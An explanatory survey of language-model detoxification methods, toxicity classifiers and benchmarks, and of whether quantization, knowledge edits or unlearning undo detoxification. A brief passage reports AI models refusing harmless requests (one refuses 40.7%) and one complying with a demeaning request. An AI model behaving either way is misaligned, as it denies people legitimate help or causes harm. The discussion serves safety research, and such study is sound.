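# Detoxification of language models and how it interacts with later updates to the same model

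## Background: toxicity, detoxification and later updates

Detoxifying a language model means changing the model, or the way software draws text from it, so that it produces less text that is insulting, hateful or threatening. Developers may retrain the model on cleaner text, steer its choice of words as it writes, or edit its internal numbers directly. They may later correct an outdated fact in the model, compress it to fit on a phone, or remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and these updates often change the same numbers that the detoxification changed. Few researchers have tested directly whether detoxification survives such updates or interferes with them. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 417 combinations of knowledge editing, compression and unlearning. It lists detoxification among the kinds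 of update a developer might want to combine, but the tests did not include it.

### How a model comes to write toxic text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer Y, made of tokens y1 to yn, after a prompt X is therefore a product:

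P(Y | X) = P(y1 | X) × P(y2 | X, y1) × … × P(yn | X, y1, …, yn−1)

Each factor is computed from two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes anew for each text. For example, *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) modifies a part of the network whose output is a matrix of weights multiplied by activations that depend on the input. Some detoxification methods make toxic answers less likely by changing the weights, and others by altering the activations while the network runs.

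Software often picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt yields many different continuations. Even an unlikely toxic continuation will eventually appear if one samples enough times.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the web and some of it toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used an automatic classifier on the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found 4.3% of its documents toxic, against 2.1% in an open replica of the corpus. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also circulated in a Reddit community that Reddit later quarantined. Newer corpora are not obviously cleaner. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) labelled three million web pages and found toxic shares of 4.1% in Common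 Crawl, a raw scrape of the web, and 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two filtered corpora. Its toxic label also covers pornography, misinformation and advice on self-harm, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

A harmless prompt can lead to toxic text because the model has learned which words tend to follow others. Gehman and colleagues examined the prompts that drew highly toxic text from every model they tested. Many were themselves toxic, but the harmless ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". Presumably, web authors often finish these in crude ways. The model CTRL, when set to imitate Wikipedia, wrote fairly clean text without a prompt but was about as toxic as the other models when given one.

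Models newer than GPT-2 still produce toxic text. Mendu and colleagues gave openings from web pages to six base models (models with pretraining only) from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. On average, the models produced harmful text after 9.6% of the openings the team had labelled safe and 76% of those it had labelled toxic. The team cut each passage at the point most likely to draw out harm, so these rates are stress-test results, not estimates of everyday behaviour.

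### How classifiers score toxicity

In this literature, toxicity means rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning content. Researchers use a classifier to judge it because they can't read millions of continuations themselves. For most of the past decade, the usual classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1, and most researchers call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, lack of respect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. It trained the classifier on reader comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

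Researchers disagree about what a score of, say, 0.8 means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that the text is toxic, since Jigsaw had calibrated the model. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes it to mean that about 80% of users would call the text toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject both readings. They argue that the score tracks neither severity nor agreement among readers, and that Jigsaw normalised it against a data set that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real corpus. This normalisation partly explains the disagreement, because a score can be a fair probability in a balanced set and much too high elsewhere. If only 3% of texts are toxic, and the toxic and harmless ones otherwise look like those in the balanced set, Bayes' rule turns a score of 0.8 into a probability of about 11%. This matters less when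 comparing one model before and after an update, provided the same version of the classifier scores both.

Jigsaw retrained its Perspective toxicity classifier without version numbers, which can make scores from different dates hard to compare. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a standard set of prompts from 2020. The number classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the prompts were unchanged. They also rescored the output of 37 models on a public leaderboard, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. If a 2023 detoxification study takes its baseline from a 2020 paper, part of the improvement it reports may therefore come from changes to the classifier.

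Perspective is also biased. Jigsaw's own early tests showed high scores for harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", and Hartmann and colleagues collect later evidence that Perspective flags African-American English too often and misses implicit hatred. It doesn't take context into account, so it can't distinguish a slur from a quotation of the slur. Its scores also match human judgments more closely for human writing than for machine writing. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that hand ratings by three of its authors correlated with the scores at 0.83 for web documents but only 0.65 for text from GPT-2. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) anticipates this sort of gap because generated text can differ a good deal from online comments in length, topic and style.

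Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day, after which nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with it. The common substitutes are the open classifier Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, which Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) use in *Beyond Perplexity* to measure toxicity in compressed models. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports that, on a set of tweets, the correlation with Perspective is 0.85 for Detoxify and 0.72 for OpenAI's service. Detoxify's higher correlation is not strong evidence that it is more accurate, because it was trained on data that Jigsaw released and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

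### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

Gehman and colleagues published the standard test of detoxification in 2020. They took 100,000 sentences from a corpus of English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Toxic sentences are rare online, so this even spread makes the set much more toxic than ordinary text. The first half of each sentence, about twelve tokens on average, serves as a prompt. The model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the classifier scores each continuation without the prompt.

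Two metrics summarise the scores. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. An invented example with three prompts and four continuations per prompt illustrates both.

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
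|---|---|---|---|
| "The bus was late again, so" | 0.05, 0.12, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | Yes |
| "My neighbour's new dog is" | 0.10, 0.31, 0.22, 0.44 | 0.44 | No |
| "He turned to the referee and shouted" | 0.71, 0.15, 0.93, 0.55 | 0.93 | Yes |

Two of the three prompts have a toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.44 + 0.93) / 3, or 0.66. Suppose a later update lowers the bus prompt's maximum from 0.62 to 0.48 and changes nothing else. The toxicity probability halves to 0.33, while the expected maximum toxicity falls only to 0.62. Because a small shift near the threshold can change the first measure a lot and the second very little, it is useful to have both.

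Both measures depend on the most toxic continuation of each prompt, so they rise with the number of continuations sampled. In the table, a third of the continuations (4 of 12) are toxic, but two thirds of the prompts count as failures. The effect is stronger with 25 continuations per prompt. If each continuation had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, about 53% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation. Figures from studies that sample different numbers of continuations per prompt are therefore not comparable.

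In the original results, GPT-3 was no less toxic than its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51, while GPT-3 had 0.50 and 0.52. On toxic prompts, both models had a toxicity probability of nearly 0.9.

### Toxic wording and harmful compliance

Everything so far concerns how a text is worded. Much recent work called detoxification instead studies whether a model complies with a harmful request or declines it (*refusal*). A model can do well on wording and badly on refusal, or the reverse.

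One prompt in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) asks for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them. DeepSeek-R1-7B began its answer with "Certainly!" and listed reasons about emotional support and stability. The answer contains hardly any rude language, so a toxicity classifier would probably let it pass, but the study counts it as unsafe compliance. Conversely, if a user asked how to forge banknotes and a model replied, "No, and only a pathetic idiot would ask," the reply would pass a compliance test because the model refused, but fail a toxicity test because it insulted the user.

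*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a data set built around this difference. Its annotators judged each question together with its answer, across 14 categories of harm, because the toxicity of a single utterance is a poor measure of harm. Accurate, calmly worded instructions for making methamphetamine are harmful, and a good answer to an offensive question can make the exchange harmless.

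Papers on detoxification measure either how safely a model answers harmful questions or how toxic its text is. Wang and colleagues pair harmful questions with prompts designed to trick the model, and report the share of answers that a safety classifier marks as safe. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow this approach in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, and their example of an ideal safe answer is an apology and a refusal. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, use "detoxification" to mean lowering Perspective toxicity scores.

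Toxicity rates can differ greatly depending on how toxicity is measured. Zhang and colleagues drew prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and found 39.5% of the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toxic. Al Hasan and Biswas also ran a Llama 3.1 chat model of the same size on ToxiGen, but used other language models to judge its responses to toxic prompts and found less than 0.12% unsafe. Some of the gap may come from how the prompts were selected and formatted, and some from Perspective's tendency to score text about minorities too high.

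A high refusal rate also does not mean that a model refuses the right things. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures.

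### Three kinds of later update

A *factual update* corrects something the model states, such as the name of a head of government. Researchers usually make one by knowledge editing, a small change to the model that alters one fact without full retraining. They then check whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, a property called *locality*.

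*Compression* reduces the memory and computation a model needs. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Pruning sets the weights that seem least important to zero, or removes whole parts of the network. Neither method is meant to change what the model says, but both alter a large share of its weights at once, whereas a factual edit targets only a few.

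*Unlearning* changes a trained model so it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour. One simple method runs training backwards on the unwanted text, so the model becomes less likely to produce it. Another scrambles the model's activations whenever the dangerous subject comes up. Kolbeinsson and colleagues test unlearning with four-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. They count it as successful if the model's score falls to 25%, the same as random guessing.

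These techniques can also be used for detoxification. Wang and colleagues use knowledge editing to make a model safer, and toxic behaviour is an obvious target for unlearning. Purpose and timing distinguish a later update from detoxification, and a developer could well apply the same algorithm to one model twice, first to reduce toxicity and then to update an unrelated fact.

### What "conflict" can mean

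Kolbeinsson and colleagues call updates composable when applying one does not make earlier or later ones less successful, and they define formal measures of composability. Detoxification can fail to be composable in four ways, each of which needs its own measurement.

- **The later update undoes detoxification.** A detoxified model becomes more toxic again after quantization, for example. To see this, one has to measure toxicity before and after the update.
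- **Detoxification makes the later update less effective.** A new fact does not take hold in the detoxified model as well as it would have in the original. Toxicity scores cannot show this; the test is the success of the factual edit in both models.
- **Both succeed, but general ability falls.** The model is polite and up to date, and worse at everything else. Researchers usually check with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, though Kolbeinsson and colleagues found such general scores a poor guide to whether updates had interfered with each other.
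- **The result depends on the order.** Compressing first and detoxifying second gives a different model from the reverse. Only an experiment that runs both orders can detect this.

The first of these is the easiest to misread, because an update can change a model's toxicity without changing how much detoxification helps. Suppose detoxification lowers a model's toxicity probability from 0.50 to 0.20, and quantization then raises it to 0.30. If quantization also raises the original model's toxicity from 0.50 to 0.60, the detoxified model is still 0.30 better. If the original stays at 0.50, the advantage has shrunk to 0.20, and a third of the benefit is gone. Researchers can't distinguish these cases without testing a quantized version of the original model. A fall in toxicity after an update can also be misleading, since classifiers often score broken text as harmless.

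## Benchmark tests of methods that retrain the model or steer its choice of words

A developer can make a model less toxic by training it further, which changes its weights, or by adjusting its word probabilities as it writes, which leaves them unchanged. The difference matters for later updates because compression, unlearning and most factual edits act on the weights. Benchmark studies have compared the two approaches since 2020, but almost always without updating the models afterwards.

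These studies compare the drop in toxicity with any loss of quality. They usually measure quality by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text. Some researchers test how well the detoxified model predicts human writing. Others use a second model to score text that the detoxified model has written. Those scores can mislead, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so gets a low perplexity, which looks good. Many studies therefore also count the different words and phrases the model produces.

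### Further training on non-toxic text

The simplest training method is to filter a web corpus and keep training the model on what remains. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in 2020, using the 2% of documents that Perspective scored as least toxic, about 150,000. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure on GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) and tested it on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity probability fell from 0.52 to 0.36, while the perplexity of the output rose from 25 to 31.

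In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Wang, Ping and colleagues trained the model on its own writing instead. They had it generate 100,000 documents, scored them for toxicity with Perspective, and trained it on the cleaner half. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next word of human-written text, but when it generates, it continues its own words and can drift into passages unlike anything in the corpus. Training on its own clean output narrows that gap.

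Retraining a model with 1.3 billion weights on filtered web text lowered its toxicity probability over the full RealToxicityPrompts set from 59% to 43%. Retraining on the model's own text lowered it to 38% with a third as many documents. Perplexity on held-out text rose slightly, from 10.2 to 10.4 with web text and 11.2 with self-written text, and average accuracy on nine language tasks stayed between 54% and 55%. The retrained model still gave at least one toxic continuation for 75% of toxic prompts, down from 90%.

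Training the same model on online comments that human annotators had marked as non-toxic raised its toxicity probability slightly, to 61%. The comments' style may be the reason, since even a civil comment thread tends to be argumentative.

Model size made little difference to toxicity before treatment. Five models with between 126 million and 530 billion weights, all pretrained on the same corpus, had toxicity probabilities of 57% to 59%. Training on text that the model had written itself cut toxic output by 37% in a model with about 8 billion weights, but by only 27% in the largest. For big models, Wang, Ping and colleagues got a better balance of toxicity and perplexity from adapters, small extra layers that they trained while keeping the original weights fixed.

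### Distilled and rewritten training text

Self-written text suits the model that wrote it. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, looked for a small body of text that would detoxify any model trained on it. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, meaning they trained it further on a small data set, using 25,150 examples of hate speech. This gave them a deliberately toxic copy. They then sampled new text x according to the score

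s(x) = log P_base(x) − log P_toxic(x),

which is high when the original model gives the text a much higher probability than the toxic copy does. Sampling on this score alone tends to produce ungrammatical text, so they allowed only tokens that the original model already considered fairly likely.

A short derivation explains why such text should detoxify. Write θ for a model's weights. If the two models' weights are close, then approximately

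s(x) ≈ (θ_base − θ_toxic) · ∇ log P_base(x).

The gradient ∇ log P_base(x) is the direction in which training on x would push the weights. The product is large when that push points away from the toxic copy, so training on high-scoring text moves the model in the opposite direction from training on the hate speech. This argument applies only to the model that produced the text. Experiments are needed to show whether the text also works on other models, but because it is ordinary text, anyone can use it to train a model with any architecture or vocabulary.

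The distilled text and ordinary GPT-2 samples both had average toxicity close to zero on the Detoxify classifier, at 0.003 and 0.008 respectively. Training on the ordinary samples also lowered toxicity in some models. It reduced Falcon-7B's toxicity probability from 0.60 to 0.46 but had almost no effect on LLaMA2-7B.

UniDetox's effect on LLaMA2-7B depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each training step). At the higher of two rates, it halved the model's toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts, from 0.58 to 0.29, but also lowered its score on the MMLU exam from 41.7% to 36.3%. At a fifth of that rate, toxicity probability fell only to 0.55. Lu and colleagues present UniDetox as needing no tuning for each model, and they reused the same settings throughout, but only the higher learning rate worked well on LLaMA2-7B.

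Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote toxic text instead of generating clean text from nothing. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A prompt asks a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights to rewrite a hateful passage while keeping its meaning.
2. At every token, the software compares that model's probabilities with those of a small model fine-tuned on hate speech. It lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most. The further apart the two models are, the more tokens it penalises and the heavier the penalty.
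3. The software samples several rewrites and keeps the one with the best average of two scores, one for low toxicity and one for similarity to the original.

They then fine-tuned four models on the rewritten passages and compared the results with those from their own runs of UniDetox. They used Detoxify to score 25 continuations of each ToxiGen prompt. In the table, diversity is the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text.

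| Model | Treatment | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 0.54 | 17.5 | 0.43 |
| | UniDetox | 0.42 | 11.3 | 0.33 |
| | Rewritten text | 0.18 | 21.5 | 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 0.59 | 7.5 | 0.41 |
| | UniDetox | 0.28 | 7.0 | 0.22 |
| | Rewritten text | 0.16 | 18.4 | 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | None | 0.79 | 16.7 | 0.42 |
| | UniDetox | 0.26 | 10.9 | 0.30 |
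| | Rewritten text | 0.16 | 22.9 | 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | None | 0.59 | 10.7 | 0.43 |
| | UniDetox | 0.31 | 10.7 | 0.23 |
| | Rewritten text | 0.13 | 25.0 | 0.21 |

Rewriting gave the lowest toxicity on all four models, and also the least varied output. Shao and colleagues warn that their models' writing can become conservative or template-like. Some of the drop in toxicity may come from this blandness, since a stock reply to a hateful prompt scores as harmless. UniDetox also reduced diversity on every model. Its low perplexity is consistent with more predictable text, so it is weak evidence of better writing.

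Most of the benefit came from the comparison with the toxic model. With the rewriting prompt alone, GPT-2 XL still had a toxicity probability of 0.48; adding the comparison lowered it to 0.26. Toxicity probability also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 for hatred of disabled people, a category absent from the rewritten passages. Although the title refers to detoxification at the source, the experiments fine-tuned models that other developers had already pretrained on ordinary web text. They did not test pretraining a model from scratch on a rewritten corpus.

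The models in that table date from 2019 to 2023 and have had no safety training. Zhang and colleagues used newer chat models and had each one correct its own output. The model first lists words that often appear in its toxic output. When software detects one of those words as the model writes, the same model judges whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it. Each original and its rewrite form a pair for preference training, which makes the model more likely to produce the rewrite than before and less likely to produce the original. The final model needs no monitoring while it writes, because the training has changed its weights.

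Training on 20,000 ToxiGen prompts reduced the share of toxic outputs on 4,000 other prompts from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training pairs written by people or by ChatGPT worked less well, leaving the Llama model at 27.8% and 25.3% respectively. MMLU scores held steady or rose. Perplexity more than doubled, from 1.9 to 4.4 for Llama and from 2.1 to 4.8 for Qwen, which Zhang and colleagues consider acceptable because the values stay below 5. The worst cases barely improved, and each model's most toxic output still scored above 90% on Perspective.

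### Steering word by word: PPLM and DExperts

Decoding methods act as the model chooses each word. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding to a token's score raises its probability, and subtracting lowers it.

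An early and influential method was PPLM, short for Plug and Play Language Models, which Dathathri and colleagues published in 2020. It works on the activations from which the model computes the scores. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It runs the model on the text so far and passes the activations to a small toxicity classifier.
2. It works backwards through the network to find which small change in the activations would lower the classifier's toxicity estimate.
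3. It makes that change, and repeats the process several times.
4. It computes new word probabilities from the altered activations and picks a token.

In later comparisons, PPLM reduced toxicity very little. Liu and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Large with 1,000 harmless prompts and found a toxicity probability of 0.518, compared with 0.520 for the untreated model. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, saw average toxicity fall only from 49% to 46% on the most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Their measure of diversity dropped from 62 to 19, and each token took 0.33 seconds to generate instead of 0.04. PPLM did much better against nonsense phrases that other researchers had designed to provoke racist text. On nine such phrases, GPT-2 produced toxic text 48% to 68% of the time without treatment and 2% to 12% with PPLM.

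Computing gradients through a network also takes a lot of memory. Wang, Ping and colleagues needed 16 high-end graphics processors to generate text with their model of 530 billion weights, and would have needed 280 to compute gradients.

DExperts avoids gradients altogether. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on online comments: an "expert" on about 1.4 million non-toxic ones and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 toxic ones. At each step, all three models score the possible next tokens, and the software combines the scores:

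adjusted score = z + α (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the base model's score, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's. α sets the strength of the correction, and the team used 2. Before combining the scores, the software discards tokens to which the base model gives a low probability, so that the correction can't promote a word that makes no sense in context.

Take the opening "The man at the counter was a complete" and suppose that only three words are possible. The scores below are invented.

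| Candidate | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | Adjusted score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 + 2 × (−1.0) = 0.0 | 52% | 8% |
| stranger | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 29% | 46% |
| gentleman | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 | 19% | 46% |

"Idiot" loses most of its probability because training on toxic comments made it much more likely than training on non-toxic ones did. The expert is included because both extra models produce text in the style of a comment section, and subtracting one from the other cancels that shared style. Replacing the expert with the base model gave a toxicity probability of 0.19 and raised the perplexity of the output to 52.

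With both extra models, GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.13. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32, about the same as with filtered training text, and diversity did not change. The extra models can be much smaller than the base model and need little data. Three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments was enough for a large reduction in toxicity. The method also reduced the toxicity probability of a small version of GPT-3 from 0.52 to 0.11. The team could access that model only through OpenAI's service, which returned scores for the 100 most likely tokens.

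The loss of quality looks much larger by another measure. Wang, Ping and colleagues tried DExperts on their model with 1.3 billion weights and checked how well the steered system predicted held-out text. Perplexity nearly doubled, from 10.2 to 19.9. Average accuracy on the nine language tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.2%, and generation took three times as long. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a steered model can write fluent sentences of its own and still assign low probabilities to many sentences that people write. For a developer who wants a model to both answer questions and continue stories, the loss of accuracy probably matters more.

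Wang, Ping and colleagues also tested a cruder method, in which the untreated model wrote several continuations and only the least toxic was returned. This lowered the toxicity probability from 59% to 39%. Generation took four times as long, but perplexity and accuracy stayed the same because each continuation still came from the model's original probabilities.

### Newer decoding methods

DExperts needs two extra models with the same vocabulary as the base model. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, find the contrast inside a single model. A language model processes text in layers, and the software can turn the activations of any layer into word probabilities, as if the network ended there. DSCD looks for three layers:

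- The "toxic" layer is the one whose activations differ most between a safe and an unsafe answer.
- The "safety" layer is the one whose word probabilities differ most from the toxic layer's.
- The "hallucination" layer is the one whose word probabilities differ most from the final layer's.

The method adds the word probabilities of the toxic and hallucination layers and subtracts those of the safety layer. It then penalises words that score high on this combination relative to the final layer. A faster version skips the search for the toxic layer and always uses the layer that the search usually picked, such as layer 28 in Llama-2-7B-chat.

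Dong, Zhang and colleagues measure how often a model answers adversarial prompts safely, so their figures concern refusal more than wording. On the SafeEdit prompt set, the average share of safe answers rose modestly, from 57.5% to 65.9% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 42.1% to 57.9% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. About a third of the Llama model's answers were still unsafe. A fluency score based on word sequences fell a little, from 7.3 to 6.9 for Llama and from 7.8 to 7.5 for Qwen. The faster version of the method added about 5% to the running time on two of the models and 16% on Qwen.

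Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave both the weights and the word probabilities alone and alter the prompt, though not in a way a reader could see. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, TIDE, shifts these numbers slightly. It has no access to the inner workings of the model or the toxicity classifier, so it finds the right shift by trial:

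1. The model continues the prompt, and a classifier such as Perspective scores the continuation. If the score is below 0.5, the software stops.
2. Otherwise it adds small random noise to the embeddings, generates a new continuation and records how the score changed. It does this several times, for example 16 times for Llama 3.1-8B.
3. It averages the noise patterns, weighting each by the change in score it caused. The average estimates which direction raises toxicity.
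4. It moves the embeddings a small step the other way and starts again, up to ten times.

In symbols, with X for the embeddings, Φ(X) for the toxicity of the resulting continuation, U₁ to U_N for the noise patterns and μ for their size, the estimated direction is

g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ.

Limiting how far the embeddings can move keeps the continuation relevant. In every trial, converting the altered embeddings back into words gave the original prompt.

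Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating three continuations for each. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%, and perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5. The 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE keeps searching until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and Perspective then grades the result. Average maximum toxicity, which fell from 0.59 to 0.16, is a fairer basis for comparison. RAD, an older method that uses a trained reward model to favour harmless words, reached 0.16 at a perplexity of 6.3 and 0.13 at 7.2. TIDE also kept its lead when they graded the output with Detoxify, a classifier the search had not used. Results were similar with Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models. TIDE's search takes up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

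In the same test, DExperts lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 63.9% to 56.2%. The prompts were harder than those in the original study, and the software almost always picked the most likely word. If a toxic word is much more likely than the alternatives, a moderate correction can narrow the gap without changing which word is picked. Detoxification results therefore depend on the sampling settings as well as the model.

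### Text by and about minority groups

Toxicity classifiers tend to score text by and about minority groups too high, so a developer who filters a corpus with one removes harmless text of this kind from the training data. A decoding method that relies on the same labels can penalise the words used in such text.

Two papers from 2021 found that detoxified models had higher perplexity on text related to marginalised groups: *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl and colleagues, and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Albert Xu and colleagues. This summary of their findings comes from *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, by Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022). Overall perplexity can easily hide such a loss. If 2% of a test corpus concerns these groups and perplexity doubles on that part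 alone, perplexity on the whole corpus rises by only 1.4%.

Welbl and colleagues also found that Perspective scores correlated strongly with human ratings, but that raters often disagreed with high scores for text from heavily detoxified models. These findings are compatible because once a method has removed most of the openly abusive text, a larger share of what the classifier still flags will be harmless text that mentions a minority. Lowering the score further at that point may reduce coverage for little benefit.

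Human raters in the DExperts study also found DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2, but by a smaller margin than the classifier did. Three raters compared pairs of continuations for 120 harmless prompts. They chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they chose GPT-2, and judged the two equally fluent. The margin is small partly because the raters saw single continuations, most of which are harmless with either system, whereas the toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25.

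Yang and colleagues treated toxicity and social bias as one problem. In their tests, DExperts had the lowest toxicity but portrayed demographic groups more unequally than untreated GPT-2 did. Their own method temporarily adjusts a few of the model's parameters while the model generates text. It penalises toxic words and also intervenes when the next-word probabilities are tied much more closely to one group than to another. If the text becomes too hard to predict, the method starts again and adjusts fewer layers. They report that this reduced both toxicity and bias.

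Most later work has not examined whether detoxified models lose coverage of text by and about minority groups. Lu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues instead check whether detoxification extends to hatred of groups absent from their training data. They measure perplexity on what the model writes, so a model that stops mentioning a group would still do well. Rewriting might help with coverage, since it keeps a passage about a minority in the corpus and removes only the abuse, but showing this would require measuring perplexity on harmless text by and about the group.

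### Later updates to retrained and steered models

None of the experiments above quantized a detoxified model, edited a fact in it or made it unlearn something, so their implications for later updates are mostly inferred. Retraining detoxifies a model by changing its weights, so an update that changes them again could weaken the effect. A developer who has kept the distilled or rewritten text can repeat the fine-tuning, but this could disturb the update.

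A decoding method is safer in that a change to the base model's weights cannot erase it, but the change may alter the word probabilities the method was built around. In the invented DExperts example, the two extra models multiply the odds of "idiot" against "stranger" by a fixed factor of about 0.09, whatever the base model does. Suppose quantization raises the base model's score for "idiot" from 2.0 to 3.0. The word's probability then rises from 52% to 75% without steering, and from 8% to 18% with it. DExperts still removes most of the risk, but the steered model is now more than twice as likely to write the insult as it was before. Restoring the old level would require a larger α, which would probably reduce accuracy further.

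Other decoding methods depend more closely on the model's internals. PPLM's classifier is trained on the activations of a particular network, so an update that shifts those activations could make it less accurate. The fast version of DSCD uses a fixed layer number, which would refer to the wrong layer if someone pruned an earlier one. TIDE is the least vulnerable to updates because it tests the current model for every prompt. An update that made the model more toxic would mainly lengthen the search, until it reached the limit of ten rounds.

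In the closest thing to a direct test, Wang, Ping and colleagues applied DExperts, a steering method, to their original model and to a version retrained on the model's own text. It lowered the toxicity probability from 59% to 18% in the original model and from 37% to 14% in the retrained one. Because 31% of the toxicity probability remained in the original and 38% in the retrained model, steering still worked on the retrained model, with a slightly smaller relative effect.

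Dong, Zhang and colleagues found less consistent results with DSCD. It raised the share of safe answers by 16 percentage points in both the original Qwen2 model and a version fine-tuned on safe answers, but by only 3 points after preference training. In a Llama-2 model without safety training, the gain was 15 points at first, 3 after fine-tuning and 5 after preference training. DSCD also added about 4 points on top of a weight edit that had already made most answers safe. Judging by the round percentages, some of these figures rest on only 50 to 100 prompts per category, so differences of a few points could be chance. The drop from 15 or 16 points to 3 is less likely to be chance, and suggests that changing the weights can remove much of a decoding method's benefit. However, all of these changes were meant to make the model safer. Quantization and factual edits are not, and could leave a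 model that needs more steering than before.

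## Benchmark tests of methods that edit the weights

Researchers can also detoxify a model by changing its weights directly, either by arithmetic or with a few training steps on a small part of the network. Some of these edits need only one example, and some take only seconds. They vary widely in which weights they change and by how much, which affects how easily a later update could overwrite them.

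### Subtracting the effect of toxic training

The simplest edit starts from a deliberately toxic copy of the model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. They then subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights, which gives one difference per weight. They call the full list of differences a task vector:

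τ = θ_toxic − θ_base

Adding τ to the original model would produce the toxic copy. To detoxify the model, they moved it the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_base − λτ

The multiple λ was chosen by testing on held-out data. If toxic training raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.34 and λ is 0.5, the edit subtracts half of that increase from the original weight, giving 0.28. Unlike UniDetox's distilled text, a task vector only fits models with the same architecture.

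Ilharco and colleagues scored a thousand outputs from each version with Detoxify and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Treatment of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
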